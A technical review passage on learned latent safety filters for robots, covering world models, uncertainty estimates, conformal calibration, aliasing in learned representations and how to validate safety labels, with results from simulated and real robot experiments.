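Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a problem that has a formula, so they could check its answers. A simulated car moves at constant speed and must steer around a round obstacle. The filter used images and the car's heading, while a second filter used the car's true position. The image-based filter wrongly classified 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe, compared with 1.1% and 0.8% for the position-based filter. From 250 recoverable starting states, the image-based filter kept the car safe in 240 cases and the position-based filter in 246.

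Learning the representation made the filter only slightly worse here, but the 2,000 random drives used for training had covered this small world thoroughly. With every right turn removed from the training data, the filter treated a state as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car.

In the second task, a simulated arm lifts a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. The baseline, SQRL, is an earlier method that estimates the risk of a future failure. It used the same world model and classifier. Each controller made 50 attempts:

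| Controller | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The difference between 28% and 20% is only four attempts and could be due to chance. SQRL is more clearly sensitive to its risk limit, since halving the limit left most attempts unfinished. In one recorded failure, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier's score didn't turn negative until step 28, when they had fallen.

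In the experiment with a real arm and an open bag of Skittles, the researchers recorded 1,300 sequences, 150 of them deliberate spills, and labelled the images by hand. They trained a careless controller on demonstrations in which people lifted a bag by its closed end, with the opening secretly sealed. This controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it, and in three of those 4 only a single Skittle fell out. A careful controller spilled one Skittle in 15 runs with or without the filter, so the filter did not prevent spills by blocking everything.

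However, the switch to the fallback is abrupt and can stop a robot from finishing its task. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) trace part of the problem to the labels. People can easily label whether an image shows a failure, but not how close the robot is to failing. The classifier's score therefore jumps at the edge of failure, and the safety value is nearly the same for risky and safe actions until the last moment. They trained the classifier to change its score gradually, and trained the value function on ordinary task actions as well as cautious ones. Their filter could then adjust an action slightly instead of replacing it, and the share of real bag-lifting runs that succeeded without a spill rose from 38% to 80%.

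### Four parts that engineers used to write

A latent safety filter keeps the logic of a classical one but learns everything that the logic works on:

| Part | Car and pedestrian, by formula | Bag of sweets, learned |
|---|---|---|
| State | Gap and speed | Latent from the encoder |
| Dynamics | Equations of motion | Transition model |
| Failure | Gap of zero | Classifier trained on labelled images |
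| Fallback | Full braking | Policy trained on imagined futures |

A classical proof takes the first three as given. Here all three are approximations, as is the value function that combines them. Nakamura and colleagues write that even a perfect solution would protect the robot only within its own representation of the world, and that their working version has no formal guarantee.

The parts can also fail separately. The Skittles filter still worked with bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table, but it failed to prevent spills from the stiffer, more papery bags of two kinds of M&M's. The researchers suspect that the encoder gave the M&M's bags similar latents to the Skittles bags, while the transition model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves. The encoder can fail too. Mootz and colleagues point out that a filter can separate only states that the encoder represents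 differently.

### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

A world model can wrongly predict a safe outcome for an accident it has never seen. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on drives that never entered a forbidden zone, then had it predict what would happen if the car steered into the zone. In the predicted images, the car jumped out of the zone to a safe position. A filter that learns from these predictions will approve steering into the zone, because the predicted outcome looks harmless.

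Their remedy, UNISafe, adds a second kind of failure. An ensemble of five or ten networks, trained separately, predicts the next latent. Where training data are plentiful, the networks tend to agree, and where data are scarce, they tend to differ. UNISafe measures this disagreement, u, in a way that discounts any randomness that all the networks expect. It then replaces the classifier's score r with

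min(r, κ(ε − u))

where ε is the highest disagreement it accepts and κ is a positive scaling factor. With κ = 1 and ε = 1, a scene that looks safe at r = 0.8 but has a disagreement of 1.5 scores −0.5. The Bellman equation then steers the robot away from unfamiliar situations just as it does from spills.

The disagreement measure depends on both the latent and the action. The predicted latent alone is a poor guide because a wrong prediction often looks like an ordinary scene. Seo and colleagues set the threshold ε by conformal calibration on held-out recordings, so that disagreement on familiar steps rarely exceeds it. This limits false alarms, but not the number of unfamiliar steps that go undetected. If even the fallback action causes too much disagreement, the robot can stop and wait for a person.

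In simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions, it failed in 41% of runs with no filter, 30% with the original latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. But UNISafe was also more cautious, overriding 38% of actions compared with 7% for the original filter, and leaving 8% of runs unfinished compared with 1%. A cruder measure that did not discount randomness cut failures to 18% but left 28% of runs unfinished.

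The contrast was greater on a real Jenga tower. The researchers replayed 50 sequences of actions that had brought the tower down. It still collapsed in 82% of the replays with the original filter, but in only 8% with UNISafe.

UNISafe's benefit depends on the training data. In a car task where all the training drives stayed clear of danger, the original filter told safe states from unsafe ones no better than chance, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each kind) of 50%. UNISafe reached 84%. When the data included 500 random drives, both reached 97%.

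### Networks that agree and are wrong

Disagreement is only indirect evidence of error, since networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues found in *Biased Dreams* (2026) that long imagined futures drift towards latents that were common in training, where the networks' predictions increasingly agree even as they become less accurate.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, produced the problem with a patch of slippery road that makes a simulated car move 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's disagreement hardly changed when the car entered the patch, and the car hit an obstacle. One step after each prediction, the encoder turns a new camera image into the latent that the model should have predicted. The distance between this latent and the predicted one is an observed error, and it was better evidence than the disagreement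 because it rose sharply on the patch.

Their filter uses this error to widen the set of outcomes it considers:

1. It records the latest error and chooses a radius large enough to cover most of the errors so far.
2. It predicts the next latent for the proposed action and draws a ball of that radius around it.
3. It searches the ball for the latent with the lowest safety value.
4. It applies the usual threshold to this lowest value.

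Suppose the predicted latent has a value of 0.4 and the threshold is 0.15, so the original filter allows the action. If recent prediction errors are large enough that the ball includes a latent with a value of −0.1, the new filter blocks the action. When predictions are accurate, the ball shrinks and the two filters behave almost the same way.

Adaptive conformal inference sets the ball's radius to a percentile of past errors. In the experiments, the target is for the ball to cover the error in 80% of steps. The method raises the percentile by four points after each error outside the ball and lowers it by one point after each error inside, so the adjustments balance when one error in five falls outside. An upper limit on the radius, set from earlier recordings, keeps the filter from becoming too cautious, but the ball can still contain latents that match no physical scene.

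Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often the error exceeds the radius, but it is loose. With the settings of their simulated arm, it guarantees with 95% probability that the error exceeds the radius in at most 47 steps of a 100-step run. The bound also assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs, which may not hold once the filter starts to intervene, and it covers errors in the latent, not spills or collisions.

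The experiments are more encouraging. A simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. The new filter had the fewest failures when the researchers added no disturbance. When they delayed the camera images or changed the model's time step, the filter completed the most runs safely. UNISafe had fewer failures under those disturbances, but it often stalled because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar.

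The researchers tested their method on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, and made 480 runs by replaying recorded actions. When the camera images were ten frames old (two thirds of a second), the best competing method rescued half as many of the failing sequences as theirs did. The search raised computing time from about 18 to 40 ms per step, still within the 67 ms available.

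This filter is reactive, so the ball can grow only after a prediction goes wrong. To cover the first few steps, the filter starts each run with the largest permitted radius. It can also miss a hazard that the encoder leaves out, because both latents it compares depend on that encoder.

### A hazard defined by an example

All these filters use a fixed definition of failure, and changing it requires training a new classifier and value function. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user change the definition at run time by supplying an image of what must not happen. For a robot that sweeps chocolates across a table, the image could show chocolates in one corner.

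The encoder turns the forbidden image into a latent. Another network, the failure projector, converts this latent and the current one into lists of numbers that are easier to compare. AnySafe then computes their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The current scene counts as a failure if the similarity reaches a threshold. During training, random images from the robot's recordings serve as the forbidden image, so the value function learns to work with many constraints.

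A similarity of 0.8 has no physical meaning by itself, so Agrawal and colleagues set a failure threshold using pairs of images that a person has labelled as alike or not. For the sweeping robot, conformal calibration sets the threshold so that, on average, at least 90% of new pairs that the person would call alike count as failures. The labelled pairs therefore determine how similar two images must be to count as a failure. In a simulated car task, the researchers labelled two images as alike if the car's positions were within a set distance of each other, and tried distances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m. With the three resulting thresholds and the same trained filter, the car's closest approach to the forbidden position averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m.

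The car still entered the forbidden region in 8% to 12% of runs, which those averages do not show. The calibration covers the similarity score but not the value function learned from it, and it does not limit false alarms.

The projector determines which scenes count as alike. In the car task, the filter's balanced accuracy was 94% with a projector and 76% without one, while a filter trained on a single fixed obstacle reached 97%. The projector for the sweeping task learned from the positions of objects in the image, so scenes count as alike when their objects are in similar places. If a user supplied a picture of crushed chocolates, the filter would probably keep chocolates away from that spot, but the brush could still crush them elsewhere.

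Within that meaning, AnySafe could adapt to various forbidden regions. In 30 recorded sweeps towards them, the objects came too close less than 2% of the time. It also recognised a region between two others, while three separately trained filters all missed it. But it can adapt only to images like those in the world model's training data.

Words may express a rule more precisely than a picture can. Tabbara and colleagues trained a single filter to follow instructions such as "avoid the milk box". When a simulated arm had to move a block past other objects, the filter cut collisions from 76% of runs to 46%, but successful placements fell from 100% to 40%. In training, they still defined failure with a distance formula computed from the simulator's true positions.

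They had hoped that a vision-language model could supply the labels instead, and tested eleven models on 500 images, half of which showed a violation of a stated rule. The best, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, correctly labeled 95% of the safe images as safe but detected 56% of the violations. GPT-5.5 detected 53%. If the missed violations have something in common, such as an object that is only slightly tilted, a classifier trained on these labels would learn to label a slight tilt as safe.

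## When does a learned representation lose the hazard?

A failure classifier cannot distinguish a safe scene from a dangerous one if both produce the same latent, even with perfect labels. Researchers studied this problem, called aliasing, decades before today's world models, in small programs that learned by trial and error.

### One observation, two situations

Chrisman (1992), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing*, describes a robot that can see only forwards and must decide whether to back up. The right choice depends on whether its battery charger is behind it, but its view is the same either way.

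Aliasing can spoil learning even when the aliased situations call for the same action. Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, consider a row of positions numbered 0 to 6, with a goal worth 5,000 points just beyond position 6. The agent can move left or right, and each extra step to the goal lowers a position's value by 20%. Position 2 is worth 2,048 and position 5 is worth 4,000, but the agent's sensors give the same reading at both, so it learns a single value for them.

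Suppose the agent always moves right and updates each position's value from the next position's value. The shared value then settles at about 2,690. The value of position 4, which is just before position 5, depends on the shared value and drops from 3,200 to about 2,150. At position 3, the value to the left is now higher than the value to the right, so the agent turns back, away from the goal. Once it rarely reaches position 5, the shared value falls and moving right looks better again, so the agent never settles on a policy.

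Whitehead and Ballard's remedy was to let the agent look around before it acts. Their program had to pick up the green block from a pile of four. Before each physical action, it shifted its attention four times and then acted on the view with the highest value. If that value was too high, the program reset it to zero, because in a fully predictable world only an aliased view keeps producing overestimates. The program learned to direct its attention to the green block, and after 1,000 piles it failed on fewer than 5%. The method needs a predictable world and, for every state, a view that resolves the ambiguity. It also has no memory, so it can't handle a task like that of a bus driver, who has to remember the exit bell until the next stop because the road ahead doesn't show that a passenger wants to get off.

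*Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning* (McCallum, 1996) describes a simulated driver that learns to weave through highway traffic by shifting its gaze and changing lanes. Its sensors have more than 2,500 possible readings, and in some situations it needs a memory three steps long to choose well. A table of every sequence of three readings would have about 16 billion entries. McCallum's algorithm keeps a memory or a visual feature only where it helps to predict reward, and it needed 143 internal states. The driver outperformed a policy that an expert wrote in two hours. But an algorithm that keeps only what predicts reward will drop any hazard that never affected the reward in training.

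A third approach, from *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994), leaves the ambiguity in place and has the agent choose its actions at random, with learned probabilities. This can free a robot that would otherwise repeat the same wrong move forever, but it is a poor solution when one wrong move would send the robot down a staircase.

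*Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2011) points out that the early methods treated aliasing as a fixed property of the task. Its method selects the agent's visual features and adds one when the existing features fail to distinguish two situations. Training also determines an encoder's features, so an encoder can cause aliasing even when the camera images differ.

### The fiber of an encoder

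Let g be the sensor, which turns a state x into an observation, and E the encoder, which turns the observation into a latent z. The fiber of z is the set of all states that end up there:

fiber of z = all states x with E(g(x)) = z

A colour camera produces the same image of an opaque bottle in a given position whether the bottle is full or empty. The encoder can also map states that produce different images to the same representation.

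Most fibers contain many states, which is usually harmless. A robot pouring rice, for example, can safely ignore the colour of the wall. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that not every visual ambiguity affects safety, and requires only that the latent preserve distinctions on which an action's safety depends. In their work on conservatism, Mootz and colleagues call a fiber contaminated for an action if that action is safe from one of its states and hazardous from another. Any filter that uses only the latent and the action will then misjudge the action in at least one of those states.

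Ordinary training can produce such fibers. In *Frozen in a Frame*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the released versions of LeWM, a world model that encodes one video frame at a time. On four benchmarks, a linear readout recovered positions from the latent with an R² of 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect, but linear readouts of velocity did no better than chance. A still frame without motion blur contains no information about velocity, so a ball rolling towards the edge of a table has the same latent as a ball rolling away from it at the same position. The model's best possible prediction is then an average of the two futures. Zhang and colleagues added a form of memory to the latent, a second set of numbers computed from the differences between successive frames. In a task where a simulated pendulum had to stop at a target, this reduced its final distance from the target by 55%.

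Encoders can also drop information that the observation does contain. The standard recipe rewards an encoder for latents that are well spread out and make the next latent predictable. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* that an encoder can meet both criteria perfectly while discarding every unstable mode, meaning every pattern of motion that grows unless a controller corrects it. In their construction, the stable part of the system is unaffected by the unstable part, so an encoder that keeps only the stable part can predict its own latents without error even while the real system diverges.

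Toso and colleagues add a training task in which a network infers the robot's actions from the first and last latents of a short sequence. They prove that, for linear systems, if the actions can be recovered perfectly, the encoder must preserve every direction of the state that the actions can reach within that sequence. The proof does not cover hazards that the robot's actions don't influence, such as a pedestrian who would walk the same way whatever the robot did.

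### A pan of wax and a bottle of rice

Kim and colleagues studied the problem on a real robot arm and distinguished two kinds of gap. In an estimation gap, the robot cannot tell from its observations whether it is violating a safety constraint now. In a prediction gap, the robot can observe a failure once it has happened but cannot predict it from earlier observations.

The wax task has an estimation gap. The robot with an infrared camera always lifted the pan off the hotplate before the wax overheated, and the robot with only a colour camera usually did not. Each used a latent safety filter built in a world model trained on 180 lifts that a person controlled remotely.

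The colour-only filter intervened well before the limit on average, though at widely varying temperatures, but its fallback action usually left the pan where it was. The likely reason is that the filter learned from a world model that wrongly predicted overheating in 15% of test predictions, compared with 0.4% for the model with infrared. In one recording of a lift, the colour-only model predicted that lifting the pan would make the wax overheat. A filter trained on such predictions would learn little preference for lifting.

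In one simulation, a small vehicle starts on a hot plate and must leave before it overheats, but the colour image shows burn marks only after the vehicle has left. The filter trained on colour and infrared images accelerated the vehicle off the plate. The filter trained only on colour images stopped it on the plate, where it overheated without producing an image that the classifier would mark as a failure.

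In the prediction gap task, the arm tilts an opaque bottle that may be full of rice or empty. A failure is more than five spilled grains, which the camera can record. One world model received only colour images, and the other also received readings from a touch sensor on the gripper. Half of the 650 training recordings used an empty bottle. The researchers then tilted a full bottle 50 times and recorded the highest spill probability that each model predicted for the actions that caused the spill. This probability was below 20% in more than half of the cases for the colour-only model, but only once for the model with touch.

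The colour-only model's estimates seem too low even for a model with no information about the bottle's contents. If half of all bottles are full and a tilt always spills rice from a full one, such a model should estimate a 50% chance of a spill. However, some tilts in training may have been too gentle to spill anything, which would lower the correct estimate.

### Why plain accuracy looked good

Kim and colleagues propose a separate test for each gap. The test for an estimation gap uses mutual information, which measures how much an observation X reduces uncertainty about the safety label Y:

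I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. It is 0 when the label is certain and 1 when both labels are equally likely. I/H(Y) is the share of the uncertainty that the observation removes. To estimate this share, the researchers train a linear classifier, called a probe, on the encoder's output and measure how much uncertainty its predictions leave.

| Task and input | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Uncertainty removed |
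|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour | 87% | 63% | 22% |
| Wax, infrared | 97% | 98% | 80% |
| Rice, colour | 99% | 99% | 96% |
| Rice, touch | 84% | 69% | 22% |

An accuracy of 87% for the wax is weak evidence that a probe can detect overheating, because most of the time the wax is not too hot. If one image in ten showed overheated wax, a probe that always answered "safe" would be right 90% of the time. At that rate, the colour probe's two accuracy scores would mean that it detected only about a third of the overheated cases.

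Balanced accuracy gives much the same warning and is easier to compute. The information estimate is also only a lower bound, since a linear probe can miss information that a larger network could extract. The final evaluation for the wax results used only a tenth of the 40 recordings available for this test.

The table shows no gap for rice, because a spill is easy to see in a colour image once the rice is on the plate. The second test therefore gives the world model three steps of real history, has it predict the next 16 steps from the actions alone, and checks whether it classifies the outcome correctly. The two rice models were right in 98.2% and 98.5% of cases. They disagreed in only about 1% of cases, but in those the model with touch was right 75% of the time and the colour-only model 25%. Most moments in a recording are probably easy to classify, because the bottle is upright or the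 rice has already spilled, so the few that depend on the bottle's contents barely affect the average.

### What the two remedies cost

For the wax, Kim and colleagues trained a third world model to reconstruct both colour and infrared images from colour images alone, so the robot needed no infrared camera after training. With this model's filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

This training did not let the model read the temperature from a colour image. Its encoder removed 15% of the uncertainty, no better than before. Its predictions of an action's outcome did improve. Their F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.99 for the model that received infrared images. The filter seems to have learned that lifting the pan helps, but not when to lift it. It intervened at a cooler average temperature than the filter with the infrared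 camera, and the temperatures at which it intervened varied about three times as much.

For the rice, the researchers left the world models alone and changed the threshold. They used the 50 spills as calibration data and accepted a 12% chance that the filter would let through an action sequence that spills. This sets the threshold at the sixth-lowest of the 50 predicted spill probabilities, which was 24% for the model with touch and 2% for the colour-only model. The colour-only robot must therefore stop whenever its model predicts a spill with a probability of 2% or more. Each robot then made 50 attempts with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one:

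| Robot | Spilled from the full bottle | Completed the pour with the empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 14% | 18% |
| Colour and touch | 14% | 60% |

Calibration made the two robots equally safe, at close to the chosen rate. The colour-only robot achieved this by refusing most pours. It poured from full and empty bottles at nearly the same rate, as one would expect if it could not tell them apart in its images. Both robots still spilled rice from one full bottle in seven. The guarantee holds only for bottles and movements like those in the calibration data.

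Neither remedy lets the robot find out what is in the bottle. A robot with a force sensor could first lift the bottle to weigh it, which would be the kind of active sensing Whitehead and Ballard had in mind. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) trains real robots to sense actively, for example by searching possible hiding places for an object. It too uses information during training that the robot lacks afterward.

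### A failure that leaves no trace in the latent

Kim and colleagues measured gaps in two particular tasks. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz and colleagues ask when a proof of safety about the latent also holds for the physical system. They start with a system of two variables:

dx₁/dt = u + c x₂

dx₂/dt = b x₁ − a x₂

Here u is the control input, and a, b and c are constants. The encoder keeps x₁ and drops x₂, so z = x₁. The true safety value is h = 1 − x₁ − ℓx₂, where ℓ > 0, and the system is unsafe when h < 0.

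Set c to zero, so that x₂ never affects x₁, and make a negative, so that x₂ grows by itself. Now compare two runs, both with x₁ = 0 and u = 0 throughout. In the safe run x₂ starts at 0 and stays there, and in the unsafe run it starts at 0.1. With a = −1 and ℓ = 0.5, the results are:

| Time | Latent in both runs | True safety, safe run | True safety, unsafe run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
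| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | −1.73 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | −6.42 |

The latents and actions are identical in both runs, so a monitor that sees only these can't distinguish the runs, however much history it keeps. Memory helped McCallum's driver because earlier readings had differed between the situations it later confused, but here the hidden variable never changes any reading. The latent model dz/dt = u is exact, so its prediction error is always zero and never makes Cao and Bansal's filter more cautious. Calibrating a threshold on the latent doesn't help either.

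Three properties together rule out a certificate, meaning a function of the latent that never exceeds true safety. The dropped variable must be invisible in the latent at all times. It must be unstable, so that it grows unless something corrects it. And true safety must fall without limit as the variable grows. Mootz and colleagues show what changes when one of these is missing:

- If c is not zero, x₂ affects how the latent moves, and a monitor can calculate it as (dz/dt − u)/c. With c = 0.01, however, an error of 0.01 in measuring dz/dt becomes an error of 1 in x₂.
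- If a is positive, x₂ stays within a limited band as long as x₁ does, and a safety margin can cover it.
- If the harm levels off, for example because h depends on ℓ tanh(x₂), which never exceeds ℓ, the filter can assume the worst case. It then has to keep z at or below 1 − ℓ.

In practice, the last case helps only if the worst state in the fiber is still safe. The temperature of a pan levels off near that of the hotplate, but if the hotplate is hot enough to ruin the wax, the worst case is still a failure. A certificate then exists, but it never marks the pan on the hotplate as safe. An engineer could also remove the third property by scoring every state below −1 as −1, but this would not make the system any safer.

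### A floor under true safety

When the dropped information is less destructive, Mootz and colleagues can prove how low true safety might fall. They call the crucial quantity the fiber defect. For each latent z, choose a reference state x_z from its fiber. The defect is the largest drop in true safety from the reference state to any other state that the system can reach in the same fiber:

D(z) = largest value of h(x_z) − h(x), over all reachable states x in the fiber of z

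The proof has three conditions. The controller must keep a latent safety score φ(z) from falling too fast, according to the latent model. The score must never exceed true safety at the reference state. And the defect must have a finite upper limit D̄ over all reachable fibers. If the system starts with φ no lower than −Lγ/α, then at all times

h(x) ≥ φ(z) − D(z) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D̄)

The term Lγ/α is the margin for model error, where γ is the largest difference between the latent's actual motion and the motion the model predicts, L is how steeply the score can change with the latent, and α is the rate at which the controller may let the score fall.

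The two-variable system shows how the defect works. Keep z at 0.5, let x₂ start anywhere between −0.5 and 0.8, and set b = 1 and ℓ = 0.5. The latent score 1 − z is 0.5 whatever the value of a. With x₂ = 0 as the reference state, the rest depends on how strongly x₂ is damped:

| Damping a | Upper limit of x₂ | Fiber defect | Floor under true safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
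| 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 0 or less | None | Infinite | None |

At a = 0.25, the system can become clearly unsafe while the latent score stays at 0.5, which still indicates safety. The general floor in the formula is zero or negative, so it does not guarantee safety by itself. To guarantee it, engineers have to raise the score that the filter enforces by both margins, then check that the filter can maintain the stricter score.

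For linear systems, Mootz and colleagues find an almost exact dividing line. If true safety depends on a mode that is both undamped and invisible in the latent, no certificate exists. Otherwise, a finite margin is enough. Engineers can check this with a short matrix calculation before they train a controller, but they need the system's equations, which are not available for objects like a bag of sweets.

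### Sixty encoders for a cart and a pole

Mootz and colleagues then tried the idea on a simulated cart that balances a pole on a track. The cart is safe within 2 m of the centre, so h = 1 − |p|/2, where p is the cart's position. An encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and its rate of change discards the position, which safety depends on. Two runs with the same starting angle produced identical latents throughout. In one, the cart started at rest in the centre and ran off the track after 9.0 s. In the other, it started 1.5 m from the centre, already moving, and ran off the opposite end after 1.8 s.

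Next they trained 60 small encoders that compress the cart and pole's four state variables into a latent of two numbers. All of them learned to predict the latent and to imitate an expert controller. Half were also trained to make the cart's position readable from the latent.

| | Plain encoders | Encoders with readable position |
|---|---|---|
| Error in reading the cart's position | 13.9 cm | 0.6 cm |
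| Average latent-model error | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Median estimated fiber defect | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Estimated bound leaves room for safe operation | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

The two kinds of encoder imitated the expert equally well. The plain encoders had slightly lower model error, although the ranges overlap. The fiber defect separates the two kinds completely. A defect of 0.803 corresponds to 1.6 m in the cart's position, on a track that extends only 2 m each way, and a defect of 0.032 corresponds to about 6 cm.

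The last row shows only what the estimates could support. In the tests themselves, 59 of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track every time. The exception was a plain encoder, which the researchers left out of the count. Its cart reached the end of the track while the latent score was still 0.26. The 29 out of 30 figure also depends on the chosen rate α. Only 3 of the 30 encoders with readable position had a useful bound at α = 1, while all 30 did at α = 8. None of the plain encoders had a useful bound at any rate the researchers tried.

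### From toy systems and two kitchen tasks to other robots

The two-variable system is small, but a single counterexample is enough to refute any general claim that a low prediction error, or a sufficiently good monitor of the latent, ensures safety. It doesn't show how often real encoders fail this way. Toso and colleagues make the failure seem less contrived, because their proof uses a standard training objective and the encoders they trained for two other small systems, a simple linear system and a linearized cart and pole, also failed to preserve the unstable direction.

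Hazards are probably seldom completely invisible outside such constructions. For example, wax melts as it heats, and a full bottle may make an arm sag slightly. More often, the trace is likely to be faint, late or noisy, which is the case where c is small but not zero. Mootz and colleagues do not determine how long a monitor would have to watch, or how much noise it could tolerate, as the trace weakens.

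The kitchen experiments are more realistic than the equations because they used a real arm and real images. However, Kim and colleagues designed both tasks around a quantity they knew the colour camera would miss, and they had a sensor that could measure it or a good substitute for it. The infrared camera also supplied the labels that marked the wax as overheated. Designers who didn't suspect that temperature matters wouldn't add an infrared camera, and the labels used in their information test would leave out temperature too. The samples are also small. With 20 successes in 20 trials, the 95% interval for the true success rate starts at 80%.

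The positive results of Mootz and colleagues are harder to transfer than their counterexample. Their cart-and-pole encoders received the true physical state as input, not images, and the theory covers encoders without memory. In the wax task, the world model's latent depends on past images as well as the current one. Estimating the fiber defect also requires records of the true state, such as the actual position of the cart, and for the bottle somebody has to look inside to get them.

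## How can a safety specification over a learned representation be validated?

A team testing a latent safety filter seldom has the true state, but it usually has images, actions and records of what happened, which let it test a good deal. The filter protects against the real hazard only if the labels capture the harm, the latent representation keeps the information needed to tell safe from dangerous, the classifier uses that information correctly, and the result still holds when the robot chooses its own actions.

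| Check | Evidence it needs | Does it need the true state? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | An independent measurement of the harm for a sample of labelled cases | Yes, for that sample |
| Latent | Logged actions with labelled outcomes, and pairs of scenes that differ only in the hazard | No, though some additional tests do |
| Classifier | Held-out failures of every known kind | No |
| Use | Outcomes of the actions that the robot proposes with the filter running | No, but somebody has to find out what the refused actions would have done |

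The checks on the latent representation, the classifier and the filter's use all depend on correct labels. If the labels are wrong, a filter can pass all three checks and still allow the harm it was meant to prevent.

### Labels that stand in for the harm

In the rice-pouring task, Kim and colleagues labelled an image as a failure if it showed more than five spilled grains. They chose this rule so that a colour camera could recognise a spill once it had happened. This reason is sensible but has little to do with harm. The rule counts six grains on a kitchen table as a failure, although they are harmless, and four grains in a gas burner as safe, although they may not be. It also counts a heap of rice as safe if the bottle hides it from the camera.

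Their wax label measures the harm less directly. It marked a failure when the wax's average brightness in an infrared image passed the level corresponding to the 72 °C limit. Suppose nine tenths of the wax is at 70 °C and the rest is at 85 °C. The true average is 71.5 °C, and the average measured from the image would be even lower because the camera's range ended at 77 °C. The label would be "safe" even though a tenth of the wax is 13 °C over the limit. Putting a thermometer in the wax, or a scale under the spilled rice, for a few dozen trials would reveal such gaps between the label and the harm.

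People also disagree about what they see. Suppose two people label the same 1,000 images, each marks 20 as spills, and they agree on 10 of those. Their labels match on 980 images, or 98%, but they agree on only a third of the 30 images that at least one of them marked as a spill. The team should report the second figure, because when spills are rare, disagreements about them barely lower the first.

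Violations that the labeller misses undermine every later guarantee. The best vision-language model that Tabbara and colleagues tried as a labeller detected 56% of violations. If a filter accepts 2% of the violations labelled at that detection rate and all of those the labeller missed, it accepts 0.56 × 2% + 44%, or about 45%, of the real violations, even though its measured rate is 2%.

Rare failures provide few examples to label, but conformal calibration needs at least 1/δ − 1 held-out failures to limit the share of failures accepted as safe to δ. That is 49 failures for a limit of 2% and 999 for a limit of one in 1,000. A team can spill rice 49 times, but it can't collect 999 collisions with people. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses arrangements of objects in a simulator, labels each by a known rule and renders an image of it, which produces as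 many failures as needed. The method covers only failures that somebody thought to render, and using it on a real robot requires rendered images that resemble the robot's own.

### Counting safe actions that share a cell with a hazard

The fiber defect from the previous section measures what a latent has lost, but estimating it requires the true state. Mootz and colleagues, in their work on conservatism, replace the defect with a count over logged actions, each labelled safe or hazardous according to its outcome.

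They face a difficulty at the start. An encoder gives almost every image a slightly different latent, so no two logged actions have exactly the same latent, and the data can never show a safe and a hazardous action on one fiber. The researchers therefore group similar latents and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. Here is an invented example with 100 safe actions and 20 hazards:

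| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor, gentle push | 50 | 0 |
| Open floor, hard push | 30 | 2 |
| Near a wall, push away from it | 15 | 0 |
| Near a wall, push towards it | 5 | 18 |

Two cells contain hazards, and they hold 30 + 5 = 35 of the 100 safe actions, so the overlap is 35%. A filter that makes one decision per cell can't do better than this without accepting a hazard:

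1. To accept none of the logged hazards, the filter must refuse every cell that contains one.
2. When it refuses a cell, it also refuses all the safe actions in that cell.
3. It therefore refuses at least the 35 safe actions in the two cells with hazards.
4. A filter that refuses exactly those two cells accepts no hazard and refuses exactly 35 safe actions, so 35% is the minimum.

The bound is strict because a single hazard makes a whole cell count as unsafe. A filter that refused only pushes towards a wall would refuse 5% of the safe actions and accept 2 of the 20 hazards. The overlap also depends on cell size. It is 100% when one cell holds every action and zero when each cell holds only one, so it is useful mainly for comparing latents that the team has divided in the same way.

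Mootz and colleagues compared three latent representations in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball to a goal and a block is placed at random. The encoders receive two successive camera images and the ball's position and velocity, so only the images show the block. Each action is five pushes, and the ball brakes whenever the filter rejects an action. The researchers label an action hazardous if it brings the ball into contact with the block or any wall, either while the ball is being pushed or as it then brakes to a stop.

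The latents differ in where the safety labels enter:

- The planner latent comes from a world model trained without safety labels. A classifier trained on the labels sits on top of it.
- The jointly trained latent comes from a world model that also learned to predict the labels.
- The safety latent comes from a separate encoder trained on the labels alone. The planner continues to use the original world model.

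With 96,000 logged actions in 900 cells, the overlap was 96% to 97% for the planner latent, 94% to 96% for the jointly trained latent and 44% to 46% for the safety latent. Halving or doubling the number of cells changed the figures, but the safety latent's overlap stayed far below the others.

### Six hundred pairs of scenes

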